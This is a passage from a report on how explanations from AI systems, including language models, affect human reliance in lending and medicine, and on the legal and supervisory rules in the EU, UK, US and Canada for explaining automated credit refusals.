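Explanations again made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped whether the answer was right or wrong, but the best format depends on how accurate the model is. Theta was right half the time, and sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, at 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for sources and explanations together. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would be 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. However, people shown both would also accept more wrong answers, which could matter more to a bank than the extra right answers.

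Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they hadn't. Those who click may be more careful anyway, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of clicking. Still, a bank could show the relevant line of the bank statement next to the claim instead of relying on the loan officer to open a link.

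Explanations that contradicted themselves also helped people reject wrong answers. One of Theta's explanations stated that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which should be fairly easy for the figures in a loan assessment.

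### What happens with professional users

The participants so far were mostly online workers with no special knowledge of the subject. Professionals catch more errors, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Explanations do not necessarily fix this. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a study by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

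In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

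The sources seemed to influence both changes to a right answer and changes to a wrong one. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in 8 of 23 if one did.

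These last groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the judgements at random. A physician who already doubted her answer may have read the sources more generously. Everyone also saw sources, so we can't tell how much of the overall improvement came from them. But the pattern is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. Their sources were mostly accurate and relevant, so a reader who opened one could find that Theta was wrong. A source that seems to support a wrong answer makes readers more likely to accept it. In a loan assessment, a link to the payslip can expose a wrong salary, while a citation of the bank's lending policy may only make a bad conclusion look more credible.

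Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

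Part of this gain may have come from better diagnoses rather than from the explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, and in 75% when asked for only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made a larger difference.

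Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 31% of those given without an explanation. They followed the top suggestion in the list of five 80% of the time. The wrong cases differed between the groups, so we should treat the comparison cautiously, but listing alternatives doesn't guarantee that people will consider them.

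### Similar cases, scepticism and bonuses

Some evidence from lending suggests that the explanation is only part of the problem. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with the researcher Tian Lu, real loan officers in a field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. A bank can instruct its staff to do this regardless of what explanations the model provides.

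A loan officer may also have reasons to avoid an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial. Loan officers who are paid by repayment rates may therefore skip the explanations that would reveal discrimination.

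Past cases may be more useful to a loan officer than highlighted words. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and others, one with tabular data and one with text. Similar examples were the only form of explanation that improved people's performance on both tasks. The participants were not experts, and the models were simple classifiers. A bank could try showing its loan officers two similar applications and how those loans turned out.

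### Measuring the reader's performance

Asking readers whether they like an explanation is a poor way to choose one. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when it came with expert-written explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly better with the explanations. Kim and colleagues' participants rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. In a second experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, by contrast, participants undervalued explanations that improved their accuracy.

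The bank should instead count decisions. Suppose its loan officers assess 200 files, of which the model gets 180 right and 20 wrong, first without the model's reasons and then, with a comparable set of files, with them. The results might be:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 180 | 170 | 176 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 17 |
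| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 176 | 179 |

When the officers see the reasons, they override six fewer right recommendations but accept three more wrong ones, so overall accuracy improves. The reasons are therefore worth showing only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than twice as much harm as overriding a right one. With or without the reasons, the officers make fewer correct decisions than the 180 the model would make alone. If the bank relies on the officers to catch errors, that should concern it more than the difference the reasons make.

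The bank needs to know which recommendations are wrong, but repayment records don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can instead plant errors in the files, such as a miscalculated debt ratio or an overdraft from someone else's statement. It needs enough errors to measure how officers respond to them, but if half the files contain errors, officers will be more watchful than on an ordinary day. The participants should be the bank's own staff, since *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, warns that results from crowd workers and simulated systems may not carry over to real users.

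Explanations for applicants need a different test. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, tested online whether consumers could identify mistakes in credit decisions caused by incorrect data or by flaws in the algorithm's logic. It compared explanations that gave an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, a list of the features that mattered, or one of two combinations of these. The bank could test its refusal letters in a similar way. It would give volunteers a fictional applicant's papers and a letter with the wrong salary, then count how many find the error and can say how they would challenge it.

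## What explanations does the law require?

A bank that refuses a loan often has a legal duty to tell the applicant why. Some laws ask for an explanation of the decision, while others ask for information about the system that helped to make it. These duties would matter most in the case of the refused applicant:

| Law | Who explains, and to whom | What they explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
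| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation responsible for the data, to the person it decided about | The decision: how an automated process used her data | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The provider, to the deployer and its staff | The system: how to interpret, supervise and override it | 2 December 2027 for credit |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The provider or deployer, to people who meet the system or its content | Only that AI is involved | 2 August 2026, with a grace period for some providers |
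| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | The decision, and the system's role in it | Unclear (see below) |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation responsible for the data, to the person it decided about | The decision | 5 February 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender, to the applicant | The decision: its principal reasons | Long-standing |

In every row that concerns the decision, the duty to the applicant falls on the organisation that used her data or decided her case. The bank can't meet that duty by referring her to the company that built the model.

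### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

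The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

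An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna refused, saying the firm had met its obligation, although the firm had told her nothing more. She went to a second court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the firm to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's account against them.

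The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the decision used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the firm's real assessment differed from the one it had shown her, it also had to explain the difference.

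The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. A believable account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough if CK's score was produced differently. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it gave CK no direct way to test the firm's account. For example, she can check that the firm holds the right address and date of birth, but not that it used them as it says.

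Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The bank therefore can't withhold information just by telling the applicant that its model is confidential. It can't hand over a closed model's weights, but the GDPR lets the authority demand information from companies that process data on the bank's behalf, which may include the model's provider.

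This right is limited to solely automated decisions, but a bank might not avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. In its SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning probably applies to a recommendation that loan officers almost always accept. The bank's figures on how often officers override the model would then be evidence in the case.

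### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act sets duties according to what a system is for. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use them properly, and to supply instructions covering their accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can supervise them, which includes understanding their limits, resisting over-reliance on them, and overriding them.

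These articles help the bank understand the system, but they give the applicant no rights. Under Article 25, a company that adapts a general-purpose model for a high-risk use can become the provider of the resulting system. A bank that builds its loan assessor on a general chatbot model may therefore have to write the instructions itself, without knowing what data the model learned from.

Article 50 covers less. It may require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or when AI has generated content, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to meet the duty on AI-generated content. Under Article 50, an applicant who chats with the bank's assistant would learn that it is a machine, but an applicant whose file a model reads in the background would not be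 told. Article 26(11) will separately require deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when they use such systems to make or assist decisions about them.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives an affected person, such as the applicant, the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need only be based on the system's output, so the right still applies when a loan officer makes the final decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so its main use will be in cases that the GDPR doesn't cover because a person was involved in the decision.

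The start date of Article 86 is hard to determine, but on a plain reading, the right to an explanation already applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, lists no exception for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

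However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. As *Article 113* shows, the Omnibus postpones nearly all of Article 6 to the later dates. A bank could argue that no lending system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that lawmakers who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have included it in the exceptions. Both arguments are reasonable, but a bank that refuses loans today would be unwise to rely on the first, especially since it will need to be able to explain these decisions by the end of 2027.

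### Britain allows more automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new articles apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026, so an applicant whom the bank refused in January still has her rights under Article 22.

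Under UK law, a decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. An organisation may generally make such decisions, but it must give the person affected information about them and let that person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Information about" a decision could mean much less than the reasons for it. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it.

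How the ICO, the data protection regulator, reads the new articles will therefore matter. It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May. It seems not to have published a final version by early October. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that the regulator describes the new law as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

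Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that the law is stricter when an automated decision involves special category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Bank statements can reveal this information through entries such as donations to a mosque or payments to a clinic. A bank that uses a model to read statements may not know whether those entries affected the recommendation, and giving them to the model may be enough for the stricter rules to apply. The simplest precaution is to remove the entries before the model reads the file, though the model could still infer religion from other information.

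### Specific reasons for refusing credit in America

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is much older than these laws and specifies more precisely what the applicant must receive. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give its specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that it isn't enough to say she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

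*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she would find it puzzling. The comment doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

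The comment was written for two kinds of lending. In credit scoring, an applicant gets points for each factor, and the lender can find the main reasons by comparing her points with an average. The comment accepts an average over applicants who only just passed or over all applicants. Suppose these are the figures:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
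| Repayment history | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Steady income | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| Time at address | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she falls furthest short on steady income, by 14 points. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on repayment history, by 20 points. The main reason depends on the baseline, as it does with Shapley values. This hardly matters when the letter lists both factors, but with a dozen factors, the choice of baseline could determine which ones the letter includes.

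In judgmental lending, a person reads the file and decides, and the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed. A lender that combines scoring with judgment must take its reasons from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score was borderline and a person then refused her.

A language model doesn't fit either description well. It has no points to compare with an average, so neither of the suggested methods works. Regulation B treats any system that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental, which probably includes a model that writes assessments. But the comment assumes that a person does the judging. The accuracy requirement applies either way. A loan officer who reads the whole file and reaches her own view can give her own reasons. If she merely accepts the model's recommendation, the lender has to find out which factors led the model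 to it.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on this subject in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Bureau had taken the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it had warned that ticking reasons on its sample form is sufficient only if they are specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2026) still listed both circulars as withdrawn on 20 January 2026.

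Withdrawing the circulars did not change the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) says that much of the Bureau's guidance went beyond the law, but it doesn't identify any error in these two circulars and calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final". NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Enforcement is changing more, because the Bureau says it is reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general keep their powers. Some states also have laws on automated decisions, which lenders have to check separately.

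An accurate reason may also be less useful to the applicant than it used to be. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that, since 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer includes the "effects test". Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another, even if the lender didn't intend this. None of the changes Cooley lists concerns refusal letters, but an applicant who learns from her letter that her postcode counted against her will now find it harder to make a discrimination claim under Regulation B.

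### What the bank could honestly write

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusal and a loan officer agrees. Whether a sentence belongs in the letter depends on what the bank has done to establish it:

| Statement | Can the bank honestly make it? |
|---|---|
| "An AI system assessed your application and a loan officer made the decision." | Yes, if the officer did more than accept the recommendation |
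| "The system read your payslips, bank statements and credit report." | Yes, from its stored inputs |
| "Without the March overdrafts, the system would probably have recommended approval." | Yes, after enough reruns of her file with a realistic replacement statement |
| "Your overdrafts were a principal reason for the refusal." | Only after similar tests of the overdrafts and the other likely reasons |
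| "These were the only reasons." | No |
| "Your postcode played no part." | No. If the bank removed the postcode first, it can say that the system did not see it |
| "The system applied our 40% limit on debt repayments." | Only if ordinary software applies the limit, or tests show that the model follows it |

The third statement is close to the kind the Court of Justice suggested, and the bank can produce it with text access alone, which helps European banks that use closed models. An American letter is harder to write, because "principal reasons" implies a ranking. The bank would have to rerun the model to test several items in the file and compare their effects, and it could still miss a reason it didn't think to test.

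The bank could reduce the problem by using the model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and overdrafts from her documents. An ordinary scorecard could then calculate the result from those figures. The reasons would come from the scorecard's points, in line with Regulation B, and the applicant could check each figure against her own papers. The bank would lose whatever the model can detect beyond the scorecard's factors, but it couldn't have reliably explained that part of the decision to her anyway.

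Copying the model's self-explanation into the letter is the easiest and most dangerous option. If the bank has never tested whether the factors in that explanation influenced the model, it has no grounds for telling an American applicant that they were "actually considered", or a European applicant that they show the principles "actually applied".

### Does a lawful explanation help someone contest a decision?

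CK's experience supports the serious argument that these rights give people less in practice than they appear to, and few people would go to as much trouble as she did. She won a final ruling in 2019, but a public authority later accepted an explanation that contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain. In 2025, the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

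A lawful explanation can also tell the applicant little. An American lender can validly give "length of residence" as its reason for refusing credit without saying how long the applicant would need to stay at her address. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* raises the technical objection that a lender can pick whichever explanation suits it. An applicant who suspects that a lender refuses one group more often than another would need figures for other applicants, which a right to an explanation of the decision about her doesn't provide.

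These rights can help applicants because many mistakes are simple. An applicant who learns that the bank recorded her monthly salary as £2,100 instead of £3,100 can prove it wrong with one payslip, without knowing anything about the model. A lender that must give accurate reasons also has a motive to avoid systems whose reasons it can't establish. And a false explanation itself breaks the law, so a court can act on it even when the refusal might have been lawful.

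This defence is convincing for errors in the data. It is much weaker for made-up reasons, whether they come from the model or the bank, because the applicant cannot detect them and the bank's motive depends on somebody checking. An EU data protection authority can check, since the GDPR entitles it to all the information it needs for its work, and it could ask the bank to rerun the model on altered files.

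## How do regulators match explanation to risk?

Someone refused a phone contract usually has much the same legal right to reasons as someone refused a mortgage. The rules that governments and financial supervisors set for the organisations they oversee more often require extra explanation as the possible harm grows. These rules must include a way to rank uses by risk and specify what happens when a high-risk use depends on a model that nobody can fully explain.

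### Four levels in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers about 97 federal institutions, but not private banks. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or assist a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. These include generative AI and systems that review applications for benefits and recommend approval or denial to an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive would therefore apply if a federal department used the bank's model to assess benefit claims. A program that only checks whether a claimant is 18, as a regulation requires, would be exempt because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

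Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The assessment covers the people affected, the type of decision and technology, the likely effects, and the sensitivity of the data. It places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines the department's duties. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but the levels below come from the proposed amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so a department should check the wording against the final text.

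| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Explanation | Final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | General, published | System may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | General, plus an individual one with each refusal | System may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | As Level II | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
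| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | As Level II | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

The published explanation describes the system's role, the data it uses and their sources, the criteria it applies, the results of any reviews, and the main factors behind its decisions. From Level II, the department must also write to each person it denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action against. The letter must state the reason for the decision, the main factors behind the system's output, and how officers used that output.

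The amendments also extended the duty to tell people in advance that a system will make or assist the decision. The 2023 version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reproduces, required no such notice at Level I, whereas the proposed text requires it at every level.

The duty to explain increases only between Levels I and II. Above Level II, the directive adds other controls. A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and at least two outside experts must review the system at Level IV, compared with one at Levels II and III. Keeping the same form of letter is sensible, because someone refused a small benefit needs a reason as much as someone refused a large one. But a more serious refusal also calls for better evidence that the stated reason is true, which the higher levels don't require. The department has to test the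 system for accuracy, bias and unfair effects, but it doesn't have to check whether the factors in its letters caused the output.

This gap matters more for language models than for the systems the drafters seem to have had in mind. The text's examples of principal factors are descriptions of a decision tree, a score or the weights of certain factors. A language model has no decision tree or point score to describe, so a department might copy the model's self-explanation into the letter and believe it had complied.

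Ranking decisions by reversibility is also difficult because a claimant can get a wrong refusal reversed only if she can contest it, and that depends partly on the explanation she gets. A department that rates a refusal as "likely reversible" because claimants can appeal is assuming that its letters explain refusals well enough for them to do so.

A department that can't meet a requirement can seek an exception. It must identify the requirement and justify its request. Two senior officials must approve the request before it goes to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The guide lists no safeguards that the board must require in return.

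### The most explanation from the least explainable models

A September 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, directly addresses models that can't meet the standard. The paper isn't binding on supervisors. It ranks the explanation a supervisor might require by how critical the use is and how complex the model is, but the ranking is a simplified illustration with no fixed thresholds. Uses typically face a higher standard if customers or regulators are likely to need an explanation, or if inaccurate outputs could have significant consequences, and refusing loans meets both conditions.

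Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of national guidance on model risk management, which is how banks check and control the models they rely on. Under this guidance, firms should rate each model by the importance of its use, its complexity, the uncertainty in its inputs and assumptions, and its potential effect on customers. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority counts a lack of explainability as part of complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it, because an opaque model in an important use gets a high risk rating and more intensive checks, including checks on how well people understand it.

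Regulators can reasonably demand more evidence about an opaque model, because its mistakes are harder to notice. But a bank may have no way to meet a demand specifically for explanation. The paper lists four limits of current methods. Explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, and there is no accepted measure of their correctness. A small change to the input can also produce a drastically different explanation, and an explanation may not hold for a broader set of cases.

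The paper suggests that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for complex models, partly because readers need different kinds of explanation. Using several would help a bank explain a model to both its engineers and its applicants, but it wouldn't remove these limits.

The guidance differs most on models that a bank buys from a vendor. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider such a model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Read literally, this would rule out a closed language model for loan decisions. Japan's regulator accepts that the firm may have to validate the model using the best information available, which could be very little. The 2011 American guidance, since replaced, allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. This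 is the most practical of the three for a bank with text access, because the bank can run these tests.

### Waivers and the safeguards that replace explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting firms use some models that don't meet the explainability standard. The model's performance would have to be "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, and the gap in explainability limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is and require safeguards in return. They argue that banning such models could prevent banks from improving how they manage risks and serve customers.

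The proposed safeguards catch some failures of a loan model and miss others:

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and repeatability tests, some by outsiders | The model recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs on the same file | A bias that affects every run equally |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs | Refusals rise after the provider changes the model | A fault present from the first day |
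| Human oversight | A debt ratio that doesn't match the payslip | A sensible-looking refusal caused by the postcode |
| Automatic shut-off | The model suddenly refuses almost everyone | Harm to a small group |

The last row is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the overall refusal rate can hide a change that affects few applicants. Suppose the bank assesses 1,000 applications a week and normally refuses 30%. The weekly rate varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the bank sets the shut-off at 35% to avoid false alarms. The provider then updates the model, and the refusal rate doubles to 60% for applicants from a few postcodes, who make up 2% of the total. That adds six refusals a week and raises the overall rate to 30.6%, which is too little to trigger the shut-off. The bank would need to monitor those postcodes separately, and with only 20 such applicants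 a week, it would take several weeks to be confident that the rise was real.

The paper suggests allowing models that calculate a bank's required capital only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. If the standard formula gives £100 million and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least £80 million even if its model calculates £60 million. The floor limits the damage from an error even if nobody knows why the model produced that figure. A decision about one person's loan has no obvious equivalent, because the harm is the refusal itself.

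None of these safeguards gives the applicant a reason. A supervisor could waive its own explainability standard, but the bank would still have to give her whatever explanation the law requires. The proposal may make little difference for language models anyway. The paper says their lack of explainability "may limit use cases to low-risk activities". A waiver meant for small gaps in explainability seems unlikely to cover a language model that recommends refusals.

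### What other supervisors count as risk

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published guidance on AI in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The association asks for meaningful explanations, especially where a system materially affects customers or the insurer's solvency, or where the insurer uses it to meet a legal requirement. Insurers could use only simple models, use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones, or pair a complex model with an explanation tool such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risk is high or the tool has limitations, they could consider a simpler model. If they can't achieve the desired explanation, they should document other measures, such as better data management and human oversight.

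This order of options is useful, but one of its examples shows how a supervisor can accept too little explanation. An insurer might tell a customer that her premium depended mainly on her driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). She can't use these precise-looking percentages to work out how much a different car would save. Shapley-based scores can predict the effect of a change badly, so the insurer should test the effect of such changes directly before it quotes the percentages.

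Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, worked with the Global Risk Institute on a 2023 report that lists four factors: what needs explaining, who the audience is, how much the use matters, and how complex the model is. Including the audience helps because a bank can't use a rating of the model's importance alone to choose between a technical report and a plain letter.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore focuses on why generative AI is hard to rate for risk. Banks generally train a conventional model for one purpose, but they can use a generative model for many, some of which have no ready set of correct answers to test it against. The authority also notes that few established methods exist for explaining generative outputs or assessing their fairness.

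Securities regulators put more weight on human control. On 25 May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued a non-binding supervisory toolkit that covers generative AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists three factors: the nature and complexity of the system, the level of human oversight, and the severity of possible harm to clients, the market and the firm.

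The toolkit distinguishes four levels of oversight. A person may use the system's output at her discretion, approve each action before it happens, be able to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead, or play no part. A loan officer who has to approve each refusal is at the second level. This counts as less risky than automatic refusal, but it reduces the risk only if she would notice a bad recommendation, and the toolkit warns that overseers tend to rely too much on AI.

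Under Canada's directive, the department instead determines the level first, and a high level requires a person to make the decision. This gives the department less opportunity to lower its rating by adding an officer who approves everything, although the rule doesn't guarantee that the officer will use her own judgement.

### What replaced the American guidance of 2011

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the model risk guidance that American banks had used since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and a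 bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk, one of the few official documents to address explainability by name. The handbook called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Both American documents among the six that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed have therefore been withdrawn.

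The new guidance can therefore cover only part of a lending decision. If a language model extracts an applicant's income and debts and a statistical scorecard makes the decision, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. If the language model misreads a payslip, the bank could wrongly refuse the applicant even if the scorecard worked perfectly.

An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*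 reports that unnamed sources told Reuters in June that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. According to the same report, the agencies were relying on existing rules about models, suppliers and consumer protection.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners assessing generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for these systems, as federal agencies now do for AI in general, and sets out four illustrative risk tiers. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, the most critical, and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. One factor is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that meets its legal duties, such as those for letters refusing credit. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC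 Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists others, including how reversible the decision is, how independently the system acts, how sensitive the data is, and whether the model comes from a third party.

Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) emphasises that the strength of the controls under this framework depends on the consequences of failure rather than the complexity of the model. The OCC's example is that a simple program allowed to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The consequences of failure are a better starting point than the Institute's scale, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant equally whether a formula or a transformer produced it. Complexity still matters because it makes errors harder to find, but the OCC can account for that through the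 factor for traceable outputs.

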